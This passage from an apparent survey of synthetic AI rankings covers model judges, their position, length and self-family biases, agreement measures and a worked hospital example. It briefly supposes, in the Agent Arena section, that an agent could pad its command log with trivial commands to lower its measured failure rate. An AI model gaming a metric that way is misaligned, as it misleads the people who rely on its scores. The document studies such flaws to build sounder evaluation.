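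In a test with nine models, the ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with Chatbot Arena's. The correlation fell to 0.867 without debates and to 0.883 without the committee's discussion. These differences are small for so few models. Swapping two neighbouring models changes the correlation by 0.017, so the debates improved the ranking by the equivalent of three swaps and the discussion by two. With 15 models, the full method had a correlation of 0.921.

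Discussion also raised the rate of agreement between two judges from 53% to 64%. The judges had read each other's opinions by then, so the increase doesn't show that their verdicts became more accurate. A debate also rewards skill in attacking an opponent, which someone who wants help with a letter may never need.

### Models that judge one another

In *Auto-Arena*, only the top models vote. *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives every model a vote on the others, in the hope that the models' different preferences will partly cancel out.

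The ranking starts with six models, each compared with every other, and the remaining models are then added one at a time. A new model first faces the one in the middle of the list, and all the other models on the list judge their answers. If the new model wins, it next faces the middle model of the upper half, and if it loses, the middle model of the lower half. About six contests are enough to place it among 60 models. It then faces its neighbours in the ranking, and repeats this step if its position changes.

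On one set of questions, the shortcut took 521,495 judgments, compared with 2,245,874 for all pairs. The correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.957 with the shortcut and 0.956 without it. The final scores give more weight to judges that rank higher themselves, which raised the correlation from 0.949 to 0.957. In the largest test, with 66 models, the overall correlation was 0.974.

Using many judges helped mainly by reducing the influence of bad ones. Llama-3-70B as the only judge gave a correlation of 0.815 on the same questions, and tended to vote for itself and related models. Qwen2-70B alone reached 0.938, close to the whole group's result. The method also selects questions whose rankings agree with the average over all questions. This makes the results more stable, but may remove questions on which an unusual model does well.

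In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), the competing models also write the questions. Each of the 12 models answered 420 questions, and the 11 others scored each answer without being told which model had written it. This required 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 judgments. With 24 models and the same number of questions, the total would be 231,840. The paper suggests using a sample of judges for larger groups.

### How current judges do

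The high correlations from 2024 and 2025 mostly come from old judges and sets of models that differ widely in strength. Han and Kim ran a more recent and demanding test. They took 4,000 battles between nine fairly strong models from Arena's public 2025 data and had five judges decide each battle with the answers in both orders. They had predicted that the judges' median tau with the human ranking would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

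| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Same verdict in both orders | Own company's win rate, compared with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 89.4% | +10.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 87.6% | +7.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 83.0% | −10.4 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 78.5% | −7.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 85.8% | +15.5 points |

The two larger Claude models were the most consistent judges but agreed less with voters than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite. The larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than voters do, but the study didn't test this. GPT-6 Luna may have done poorly because the researchers ran it with reasoning turned off. A majority vote of all five judges reached a tau of 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges alone.

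More judgments wouldn't have corrected the weaker judges' errors. On 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 battles to reliably identify the voters' favourite in 22 of them. Opus failed to do so for eight pairs and Luna for 16, even with all the available battles.

Agreement on individual battles is lower still. Han and Kim report that Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 English battles from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from the voters themselves. When Lushtaku and colleagues judged 200 battles, their kappa with the original voters, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.2. The best model judge in their English test reached 0.17.

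Lushtaku and colleagues also used model judges to estimate scores on Arena's scale. Their judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, which they convert into a win probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (A's score − B's score)))

Scores of 8 and 6 give A a 65% chance of winning, and scores of 10 and 1 give it 94%. The Bradley-Terry fit uses these probabilities instead of plain wins and losses, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one. On 2,000 battles between 20 models, the models' estimated scores differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 points. Some of this error is due to chance, because there were only about 100 prompts per model. A developer can use an estimate this rough to check whether a new model is competitive, but not to rank today's leading models.

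In some synthetic arenas, changing the judge barely changes the rankings. *Before the Action* (2026) ranked 16 models on how well they propose hypotheses, first with one judge and then with another, and the models moved by an average of 1.17 places. The choice between those two judges therefore made little difference, but both could share preferences that people don't have. *RankJudge* (2026) found much larger differences between judges when it gave 21 of them pairs of conversations in which one was clearly worse. Their scores spanned nearly 1,200 points, and several models with downloadable weights beat proprietary ones, which suggests that a judge's price or fame is a poor guide to how well it judges.

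Since July 2026, Arena itself has shown automatic scores, called AutoEval, for models that are still waiting for human votes.

### Correcting for order, length and family

A language model judge can give a different verdict on the same two answers when their order is swapped. Han and Kim's judges were inconsistent in 11–22% of battles. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and either average the results or count a contradiction as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments but keeps either model from benefiting from its position.

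Like human voters, judges also tend to favour long and detailed answers. When Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer in more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, below the original's 41.7. Style control can also remove credit for useful detail, as it can with human votes.

A judge's preference for its own model family is harder to measure. Arena found that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer them. But a judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) therefore compares the judge's verdicts with "gold" judgments that stand in for true quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in earlier experiments and estimates that correcting it could reduce the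 measurement error by 89.6%.

The last column of the table above has a similar problem. If voters choose a model 60% of the time and a more consistent judge chooses it 80% of the time, the judge seems to favour it by 20 points, even if both just think it is better. Google's models ranked first and fourth among the nine with voters, so consistency could explain part of Flash-Lite's preference for them, but it can't explain why Opus and Sonnet ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth when voters ranked it seventh.

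An operator can exclude judges from the competitors' model families, as *Auto-Arena* does, or combine judges from several companies. Combining them helps only if their preferences differ, and a bad judge can still worsen the result, as the five-judge majority shows.

OSCAR, the method that Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates all three effects together with the scores. The probability that a judge prefers the answer in first position is

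P = 1 / (1 + e^−(g(a − b) + p + l × L + f × F))

Here a and b are the scores of the models in first and second position. The sensitivity g measures how strongly the judge responds to a difference in quality, and p is its preference for the first position. L compares the lengths of the two answers. F is 1 if only the first answer comes from the judge's family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Each judge has its own g, p, l and f. The operator has to record which answer came first.

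Judging each pair of answers in both orders doesn't fully correct for position bias. Suppose a judge that ignores position picks the better of two answers 73% of the time. Another judge is just as sensitive to quality but picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. It picks the better answer 96% of the time when that answer comes first, but only 23% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 60%, so the judge looks much less sensitive to quality than it is.

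For answers of nearly equal quality, averaging reduces the measured sensitivity to about 1 − D² times the true sensitivity, where D is the share of times the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the share of times it picks the second. In the example, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the measured sensitivity is about 36% of the true sensitivity.

With a single judge, this mostly shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order. It matters more when an operator combines several judges and gives less weight to those that seem insensitive. Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 judgments from four datasets with 10 to 20 judges each. Adding the position term reduced prediction error on new prompts by 14–23%, and on three datasets it changed which three judges looked least sensitive. On MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude v1 into first place, in line with human votes.

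On the Chatbot Arena data, the position term lowered the error from 0.615 to 0.529, and adding the length and family terms lowered it only a little further, to 0.522. The position term also improved predictions of human votes on MT-Bench, but only by about 1.5%. An operator with one fairly consistent judge can therefore expect OSCAR to change the ranking very little.

OSCAR can't always separate family preference from quality. Suppose all models and judges come from two companies, and every judge picks each company's answers half the time. The models may be equally good, or the first company's model may be better, with the first company's judge underrating it and the second company's judge overrating the second company's model. Both cases would produce the same votes, so collecting more votes from these judges can't show which is true.

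Adding a judge from a third company with no model in the ranking solves the mathematical problem if the judge is neutral, but it may not be. In Han and Kim's test, GPT-6 Luna gave Anthropic's models a win rate 24.5 points higher than human voters did. OSCAR's family term doesn't cover this preference for another company's models, and detecting it required human votes on the same battles.

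## Building a ranking from data that already exist

An operator with few voters can build a ranking from existing data. Arena has collected millions of votes, researchers have paid experts to compare answers, and many organisations keep old questions, graded answers or records of which AI tools people use. But people produced these data for other purposes, so the operator has to assume that they reflect the preferences the new ranking is meant to measure.

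### Predicting a ranking for each prompt

The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives a model the same strength on every prompt. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, let the strength depend on the prompt z:

P(A beats B on prompt z) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(z) − a(z)))

To estimate these strengths, they took a small language model and replaced the layer that chooses its next word with one that outputs a number for each ranked model. They then trained it on prompts and votes from past battles, adjusting it to make the actual votes as probable as possible. A vote on one prompt also changes the predictions for similar prompts, so a vote on a question about joining two database tables helps rank models on other database questions.

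This matters most for rare topics, which get too few votes for a ranking of their own. Frick and colleagues estimate that Arena would need around a million votes in total to rank models separately on the database language SQL.

The researchers trained several versions on up to 1.5 million votes covering 130 models and tested them on 41,507 other votes. The overall leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than a coin toss, and the best version improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin.

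In January 2025 they also entered four versions in Chatbot Arena as if they were chatbots. Each version passed the user's prompt to whichever of 34 models it predicted would do best. All four scored higher than Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest single model available to them, which had 1,364 points. The best version took first place with 1,389. If the versions shared their 8,616 battles equally, each score had a margin of error of about 15 points. The highest of the four scores is also probably a little too high by chance. But all four beat the strongest single model, so choosing a model for each prompt probably helped.

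To rank models for a whole organisation, the operator can feed in a sample of its prompts, average the predicted win rates and fit one Bradley-Terry model to the averages. Suppose A should win 90% of the time on one prompt and 50% on another. The average is 70%, which gives A a lead of 147 points. Averaging the strengths instead would give a lead of 191 points, which corresponds to a 75% win rate.

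Nobody has to vote on these prompts. For Chinese prompts and for maths prompts, a sample of 100 to 250 was enough to produce a ranking close to the one from actual votes. But both are large categories with many training votes, so the method may not work as well for a rare topic.

### Where past votes stop helping

Frick and colleagues tested the predictor on unfamiliar prompts using LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers in subjects such as maths, coding and data analysis. When the largest version of the predictor chose a model for each question, the answers scored 59.3. Always using Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored 59.2, so choosing a model for each question helped very little. The five smaller versions all scored lower than Claude.

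The predictor did avoid ChatGPT-4o, which was one of Arena's top models at the time but scored only 49.4 on LiveBench. Somebody who relied on the overall ranking could therefore have done much worse. But maths and coding, which LiveBench tests, are also common on Arena. A question about a lease or a discharge letter may be much less like the training prompts, and the predictor will still produce a ranking for it. An operator should therefore check whether the training data contain enough similar prompts.

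The predictor can't rank a model that had no votes in its training data, because it has no output for that model. Adding one requires new votes and more training. The votes can be on any topic, which helps a niche arena, but they may then provide little evidence of how the new model does on the niche topic. The predictor also doesn't use the models' answers as input, so it can't measure whether a hospital's own instructions and reference documents improve a model's answers.

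The predicted preferences are those of the people who voted. A ranking for medical prompts, for example, shows which answers Arena's visitors would probably choose, and most visitors are not doctors. It can therefore favor a model because visitors like its long answers or don't notice a wrong dose.

Old votes can also reflect old standards. One version of the method uses "both are bad" votes to estimate whether a model is good enough, as well as whether it is better than others. It sets the probability of such a vote at

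P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

If two equally good models get this vote in 15.5% of battles, each has a strength of about 1.0. If the share rises to 23.3%, their strength falls to about 0.5, a drop of 88 points on the chess scale. Chen and colleagues found this rise for pairs of models that had not changed. An operator can use such votes to compare models from the same period, but not to decide whether a model meets today's standards.

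### Keeping expert votes as a fixed dataset

Votes from specialists avoid the problem of amateur voters. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience writing AI research papers to compare literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic. The researchers took topics from frequently cited reviews and assigned each one to experts who knew it. The experts compared anonymous drafts for coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for further research and overall usefulness, and explained their choices.

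The researchers published about 3,000 of these judgments as a fixed dataset, together with the topics and drafts. Humans wrote some of the drafts, and AI systems won 208 of their 904 decisive comparisons against these, or 23%.

Other researchers can now test any automatic judge against the same expert votes. But a new AI system has no votes in the dataset, so ranking it requires either more expert work or a judge that can imitate the experts. Zhao and colleagues first asked language models to judge the drafts without help. They then built LitJudge, which also gives the model similar comparisons with the experts' verdicts and good research suggestions from human-written drafts. The table lists each judge's rank correlation with the experts on overall usefulness.

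| Judge | Without examples | LitJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.467 | 0.792 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | 0.952 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | 0.976 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.636 | 0.673 |

Randomly chosen examples raised Qwen's correlation only to 0.634, so choosing similar ones mattered. But switching from Qwen to Claude improved the result as much as giving Qwen the examples.

Qwen disagreed with the experts mostly about the human-written drafts, which the experts ranked first out of ten and Qwen ranked eighth. For the nine AI systems alone, the scores in the paper give a rank correlation of 0.97 between Qwen and the experts, even without examples. For all ten competitors, the correlation is 0.64. The paper reports a lower figure, 0.467, perhaps because the researchers calculated it from a sample of 500 comparisons.

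An operator who only wants to rank AI systems may therefore gain much less from LitJudge than the table suggests. Part of its improvement could also come from the research suggestions it shows the judge, which are taken from human-written drafts and so may help the judge recognise human writing.

In a small trial with biology reviews, LitJudge raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.88. Zhao and colleagues warn that medicine and law may also need strict checks of facts, safety and citations. A fixed dataset of preferences can't replace these checks, and it can keep reflecting the experts' tastes long after their field has changed.

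### Matching real questions to old exams

*MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) avoids votes and judges by using exam questions with known answers. Most exams don't resemble what people ask a chatbot, so it selects the questions that come closest.

To build MixEval, researchers trained a language model that found about 2 million user questions in a huge collection of web pages. After further filtering, they searched 18 existing benchmarks for the question closest in meaning to each one. MixEval consists of 4,000 of these benchmark questions. A harder version, MixEval-Hard, contains 1,000 questions that many models got wrong, chosen by a method that gave more weight to mistakes by the better models.

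The resulting rankings correlated at 0.93 and 0.96 with Chatbot Arena's ranking of May 2024. Taking an equal number of questions from every benchmark gave a much lower correlation, so the matching helped. Testing a model took 6% of the time and cost of the full MMLU exam.

The researchers estimate that a score on Chatbot Arena would cost $2,936 at five cents a vote. That assumes almost 59,000 votes, but Arena can list a model after 1,000, which would cost $50. The saving is therefore much smaller for someone who needs only a rough score.

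Even a correlation above 0.9 leaves room for large errors on individual models.

| Model | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | Arena score, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 64.7 | 1,287 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 88.8 | 62.6 | 1,256 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.1 | 63.5 | 1,248 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.7 | 42.8 | 1,178 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.7 | 43.0 | 1,102 |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored practically the same on both versions, but Haiku was 76 points ahead on Arena, which corresponds to winning 61% of their battles. Voters evidently liked something about Haiku that the exams didn't measure. The MixEval scores of the three best models were less than one percentage point apart, too close to rank reliably with 4,000 questions. Ranking today's models would require harder benchmarks.

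The method also assumes that every real question has a reasonable equivalent in a benchmark. It picks the most similar benchmark question even if none is very similar. For example, it might pair a request to make a letter kinder with a reading exercise that mentions a letter. A niche operator can use this approach if its field has good benchmarks, but should read a sample of the matches first.

Ni and colleagues can produce a new version of their benchmark within a minute by drawing different web questions. This changes about 85% of the benchmark questions but hardly moves the models' scores. Changing the questions stops developers from preparing for one particular version. It doesn't help if a model has memorised the underlying benchmarks, because every version draws on the same public questions.

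### Imitating a judge in 18 languages

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Thakur, Kazi and colleagues (2024) built a "synthetic arena-based" benchmark from an existing collection of questions. Native speakers of 18 languages had written the questions, and people had marked which Wikipedia passages were relevant to each question. The researchers gave 19 models the questions and passages and asked for answers with citations.

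They then automatically measured, among other things, whether each answer was in the right language, whether it cited the relevant passages, whether those passages supported its sentences, and how much it overlapped with an answer from GPT-4. Separately, GPT-4o judged all 171 pairs of models on 100 questions in each language, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned its choices into model strengths. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict these strengths from the automatic measures.

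The predicted ranking had an average Kendall's tau of 0.909 with GPT-4o's ranking, so the two put about 95% of model pairs in the same order. German had the lowest tau, at 0.825, and Swahili the highest, at 0.958. But for each language, the forest's training data already included the strengths of 17 of the 19 models.

A predictor like this is most useful for new models. The researchers tested how well it handled them in seven languages by repeatedly leaving four randomly chosen models out of the training. They measured the result with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. R² was at least 0.95 on the models used for training. On the models left out, it was 0.83 in Telugu but 0.50 or lower in the other six languages, with a low of −0.03 in Japanese, so the predictor was unreliable for adding new models to a ranking.

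None of these figures measures agreement with people. GPT-4o was both the judge and a competitor, and the automatic measures compared every answer with one from GPT-4, so OpenAI's models may have had an advantage.

The main reason for the predictor was cost. Judging all pairs of 19 models with GPT-4o cost $5 to $10 per question, or $500 to $1,000 for each language. At the average price that Han and Kim paid in 2026, the 17,100 judgments for one language would cost about $45, although judging long answers with sources may cost more. Most operators can now afford to use the judge directly. The automatic measures are still useful for finding out why a model loses, for example because it answers Bengali questions in English.

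### Counting what people use

An operator can look at which models people use instead of asking which they prefer. In April 2025, during the dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested using the rankings of OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models from many companies. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, quotes his argument that OpenRouter's customers have real tasks and good reasons to choose well, and are "directly voting for some combo of capability+cost". Karpathy added that OpenRouter did not yet have enough users or a wide enough range of uses.

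The two rankings differed considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first on OpenRouter that month with 1.21 trillion tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was second with 1.04 trillion. On Chatbot Arena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only 20th.

Willison points out that one large customer could change the order. Moving 90 billion tokens a month from Claude to Gemini would have been enough to swap the top two, even if no other customer switched. Counting customers instead of tokens, or limiting how much each customer can contribute, would reduce this problem. It would also reduce the distortion from wordy models, which use more tokens for the same work.

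Market share also depends on price, habit and availability. Several models near the top of OpenRouter's table were free. A buyer may want a ranking that takes price into account, but can't tell from market share whether a free model is popular because it is good or because it costs nothing. A new model also starts with no users, however good it is.

### What counts as success in Agent Arena

Agent Arena also uses records of real work, but users' choice of model doesn't determine the result. An agent consists of a language model and the software that gives it tools, and may include other models for smaller jobs. Arena picks these components at random for each session and compares how well the sessions go, a method it calls causal tracing. Because the assignment is random, no model systematically gets easier tasks or more patient users, so a difference in success can be attributed to the component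 itself, as in a randomized medical trial.

The difficult part is deciding what counts as success. *Agent Arena*, the company's June 2026 post, describes several signals taken from the sessions. Under one, a task counts as a success if explicit praise is more frequent than complaints. Another, steerability, records whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A third, Bash Recovery, measures how many turns an agent needed to recover after an error on the command line, where it types instructions to the computer.

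The last two signals could reward the wrong agent. Suppose agent A makes ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixes nine of them when corrected. Agent B makes only two and fixes one. The original steerability score would be 90% for A and 50% for B, although B's user had far less to correct.

On 30 September, Arena changed the signal to include every turn it can assess, so agents now get credit for getting things right the first time. If every turn without a correction counts as a success, then in the example A has at least 90 successes and B has at least 98. The new signal also gives more weight to repeated corrections than to a mistake the agent fixes at once.

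Bash Recovery had a similar flaw, because an agent that made no errors got no credit. The signal also counted any successful command after an error as a recovery, even if the command was unrelated to the error. Its rules sometimes counted a search with no results as a failure or missed real errors. On 12 October, Arena replaced Bash Recovery with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command, and many models changed rank.

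The new measure may also be flawed, because an agent can lower its failure rate by running simple commands that can't go wrong. If two of its ten commands fail, the rate is 20%, but running ten of these simple commands as well brings it down to 10%. Under the new steerability signal, a user who gives up without complaining may look like one who had nothing to correct. Operators should therefore read some of the sessions that score best and worst on any new signal, and check that the high-scoring ones went well.

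Arena (2026) updated the signals again on 18 November and introduced an overall Agent Arena Index. Frequent changes are reasonable for a new method, but scores from before and after a change aren't comparable unless the operator recalculates the old ones. Arena promised recalculated scores for both autumn changes.

Ranking models by signals also requires many users. Arena said it added automatic scores to its leaderboards because signals take time to collect. A small organisation can still assign models to its staff at random and record corrections, but getting a clear result may take as long as it would with votes.

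### A worked sketch for a hospital

Suppose a hospital pharmacy answers questions from doctors and nurses about medicines, and wants to know which of five AI models drafts the best replies. It has 2,000 past questions. For 400 of them, it also has answers from two pharmacists, to which a senior colleague gave different grades. Only three pharmacists have time to vote, and each can compare 40 pairs of answers at four minutes a pair, so the hospital will get 120 votes.

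The pharmacy first removes details that could identify patients and leaves out questions whose correct answer has since changed. If 50 questions are outdated, the numbers below change only slightly.

Next, it tests a model judge on the 400 graded pairs, using 200 as examples and the other 200 as a test. For each test question, the judge sees three similar questions from the example group with their better and worse answers, as in LitJudge. It then chooses between the test question's two answers without seeing their grades. If the judge picks the higher-graded answer 160 times, its accuracy is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 86%.

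Before ranking the models, the pharmacy checks them for dangerous mistakes. All five answer the 400 graded questions, and a pharmacist reviews any reply whose dose, drug interactions or warnings differ from those in the best graded answer. The pharmacy drops any model that makes a dangerous mistake, however well it writes. A model that makes none could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.75% for such mistakes, so a pharmacist should keep checking its drafts.

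The models then answer the other 1,600 questions, using the same instructions and reference documents they would have in daily use. If all five models remain, this produces 8,000 answers. Comparing all ten pairs of models in both orders takes 32,000 judgments, or about $83 at $2.60 per 1,000. At that price, the pharmacy has no reason to use only a sample of its questions.

The judge's mistakes make the models look more alike. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, regardless of which model wrote the better answer, a true win rate of 60% will appear as 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). With 1,600 questions, the pharmacy can reliably detect a measured win rate of 54%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 57%, but it may miss smaller differences.

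A judge may also favour one model's style, and this wouldn't show up in the graded pairs because people wrote all of those answers. The pharmacy should use its 120 votes to compare the two leading models on questions chosen at random from the 1,600. Suppose the judge picks A over B on 58% of all questions. On the 120 questions with votes, it picks A on 60%, but the pharmacists pick A on only 52%. The judge overrates A by 8 percentage points, and subtracting these from 58% gives 50%, a tie. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applies this kind of correction to Bradley-Terry strengths.

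The corrected figure still depends on the votes, and its margin of error depends on how often the judge and the pharmacists disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the pairs, the margin is about 8 percentage points, hardly better than the 9 points from using the 120 votes alone. If they disagree on only 5%, it falls to about 5 points. A good judge can therefore make a small number of votes much more informative. A mediocre one adds little to the choice between the leaders, although it may still have helped to rule out the weaker models. Since the result is this close to a tie, the pharmacy can choose the cheaper of the two.

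A law firm could use the same method with past questions from clients and memos graded by its partners. It would have to remove more old questions, because a change in the law can make an excellent memo wrong. It should also check that every case the models cite exists and supports the point it is cited for. If client files are not allowed to leave the firm, the competing models and the judge have to run on the firm's own computers, which limits the comparison to models with downloadable weights.

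## Testing a synthetic ranking against human votes

The pharmacy's 120 votes check a judge on one pair of models. To test a whole synthetic ranking, an operator needs human votes on many pairs, preferably on the same battles the judge decided. The operator must also choose a measure of agreement, and a substitute can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose voters and a model judge each decide the same 200 battles between every pair of three models, with no ties.

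| Pair | Voters prefer the first model | Judge prefers the first model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 85% |
| A against C | 70% | 75% |
| B against C | 55% | 48% |

The simplest measure is the share of battles in which the judge and the voter pick the same answer. Say this is 64%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, but a judge that ignored the answers and drew its verdicts at random, at the rates in the table, would still agree with voters 56% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

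kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement at 56%, kappa is about 0.19.

Rank correlation ignores single battles and compares the order of the models. The voters' order is A, B, C and the judge's is A, C, B. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. The other common measure, Spearman's correlation, uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. For n models,

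correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here B and C each move by one place, which gives 1 − 12 / 24 = 0.5. Spearman's correlation is usually higher than tau, so one study's tau isn't directly comparable with another's Spearman correlation.

The third measure is the share of pairs that the substitute separates with confidence. The judge's 95% intervals exclude 50% for A against B and A against C but not for B against C, so it separates two of the three pairs. The voters separate the same two pairs, and the judge has both in the right order. It reverses only B and C, which the voters hadn't separated, so the tau of 0.33 understates how well the judge matches the voters.

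Finally, the operator can compare the judge's win rates with the users'. They differ by 25, 5 and 7 percentage points, an average of 12. Such errors matter to a buyer deciding whether A is worth a higher price than B, because A wins 85% of battles when the judge votes but only 60% when users vote.

Han and Kim applied the third measure to their five judges. Arena's voters had a statistically clear favourite in 23 of 33 pairs of models. The table shows how often each judge also found a clear winner, and how often that winner was the voters' favourite.

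| Judge | Clear winner, out of 23 pairs | Same winner as the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Majority of all five | 21 | 20 |

Opus and Sonnet look better here than their tau of 0.67 suggests. They left several pairs undecided but were right on nearly nine in ten of the rest. When Luna picked a clear winner, it was right only half the time, no better than guessing.

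### A correlation of 0.95 with the wrong winner

Suppose voters rank ten models from 1 to 10. A substitute orders the seven weakest correctly but reverses the top three.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th to 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | A | B | C | D, E, F, G, H, I, J |
| Substitute | C | B | A | D, E, F, G, H, I, J |

If a synthetic ranking of ten models matches the human ranking except that it swaps A, in first place, with C, in third, the two rankings still correlate strongly. A and C each move by two places, so the squared differences add up to 8, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 8) / 990 = 0.95. Kendall's tau is (42 − 3) / 45 = 0.87, because 42 of the 45 pairs are in the right order and 3 are reversed. However, somebody who uses the synthetic ranking to choose the best model will pick the one that human voters ranked third.

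The more weak models a test includes, the less the top of the ranking affects the correlation. Yin and colleagues report a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments for a ranking of 66 models. A ranking of that length could have its top 16 models in reverse order and still have a Spearman correlation of 0.97. There is no reason to think such an extreme error happened here, but the correlation alone isn't enough to rule it out.

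An operator can measure how serious a wrong choice is by comparing the human score of the substitute's top model with the highest human score. If voters' top model, A, has 1,500 points and the substitute picks C, which has 1,420, the gap is 80 points, and users would prefer A in about 61% of battles. If C has 1,497 points, the mistake hardly matters.

Correlations are also weak evidence when there are few models. In Han and Kim's test of nine models, the difference between a tau of 0.89 and one of 0.67 was the order of four of the 36 pairs. Every judge's tau was within the range that random mistakes could have produced. The correlations therefore couldn't show whether a judge favoured certain models, although comparing win rates by company could.

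Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) object in *The Progress Illusion* that researchers usually validate judges in a different setting from the one where developers use them. A developer typically wants to know whether this week's version of a model is better than last week's, so Xu and colleagues test judges on pairs of systems close in capability.

Arena's AutoEval scores models automatically using a reward model, which is trained to give each answer a number for its quality. Arena trained it on millions of its votes, cast up to the end of April 2026, and tested it on more than 40 models released later. Arena reports a rank correlation with the human scores above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. Even with human votes, Arena treats models within 5 points of each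 other as indistinguishable.

This is strong evidence that a substitute can place new models well, although Arena was testing its own product. AutoEval is less useful at the very top of the ranking. September's top ten on Text Arena were within 15 points of each other, so none of those pairs was in the range where AutoEval had a perfect record.

### Ranking judges by the rankings they produce

A judge that is good at single battles isn't always good at ranking models. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues at IBM (2024) tested 48 judges. Eight were reward models, and the other 40 were ten language models, each asked in four ways: for a score from 0 to 100, for a verbal grade from "very bad" to "very good", for a yes or no on whether the answer was good, and for a comparison with a baseline answer. Each judge assessed the answers of 63 systems to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and the researchers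 compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts.

The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with verbal grades, reached a tau of 0.83, meaning it ordered about 91% of pairs as voters did. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. The method of asking for a verdict mattered nearly as much as the choice of language model. Scores and grades produced better rankings than comparisons with a baseline, except with GPT-4o. An operator building a head-to-head ranking may therefore get a better result by having the judge grade each answer separately and then comparing the grades.

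The judges that did best on RewardBench, a test of choices between single answers, were not always the best at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues explain that a judge will misplace a system if its mistakes all favour that system, even if there are only a few, while a judge that makes more mistakes but spreads them evenly may still get the order right. In their data, judges with stronger favourites tended to produce worse rankings, with a correlation of −0.56 between bias and ranking quality.

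Many judges also favoured the same models. Most overrated Athene-70B and often put it first. Voters ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

Some judges exaggerated the gaps between systems. Where voters preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. On the chess rating scale, that increases a lead of about 240 points to more than 380. More decisive judges tended to rank systems better (a correlation of 0.55), and they need fewer prompts to show which of two systems is ahead. Operators can accept the exaggeration if they need only a ranking, but they have to correct it if they publish win rates.

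The human voters and the judges saw answers to different prompts, because Chatbot Arena hadn't published the prompts and answers behind its ranking. This weakens the study as a test of judges. Gera and colleagues also say they can't draw conclusions about specialised fields or languages other than English.

### Judges and experts in specialised fields

A judge that works for everyday chatbot prompts may fail on the niche task where an operator needs a substitute for human votes. *SciArena* tested this with 2,000 votes on questions about scientific literature, 500 from each of four disciplines. The researchers left out ties and balanced the votes between the two sides, so guessing would match 50% of the votes.

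| Judge | Agreement with the human votes |
|---|---|
| o3 | 65.1% |
| o4-mini | 64.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.5% |

Two experts agreed with each other 82% of the time on a separate sample, so differences of opinion explain only part of the judges' errors. With 2,000 votes, each figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, and the order of the top three is uncertain. These judges are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

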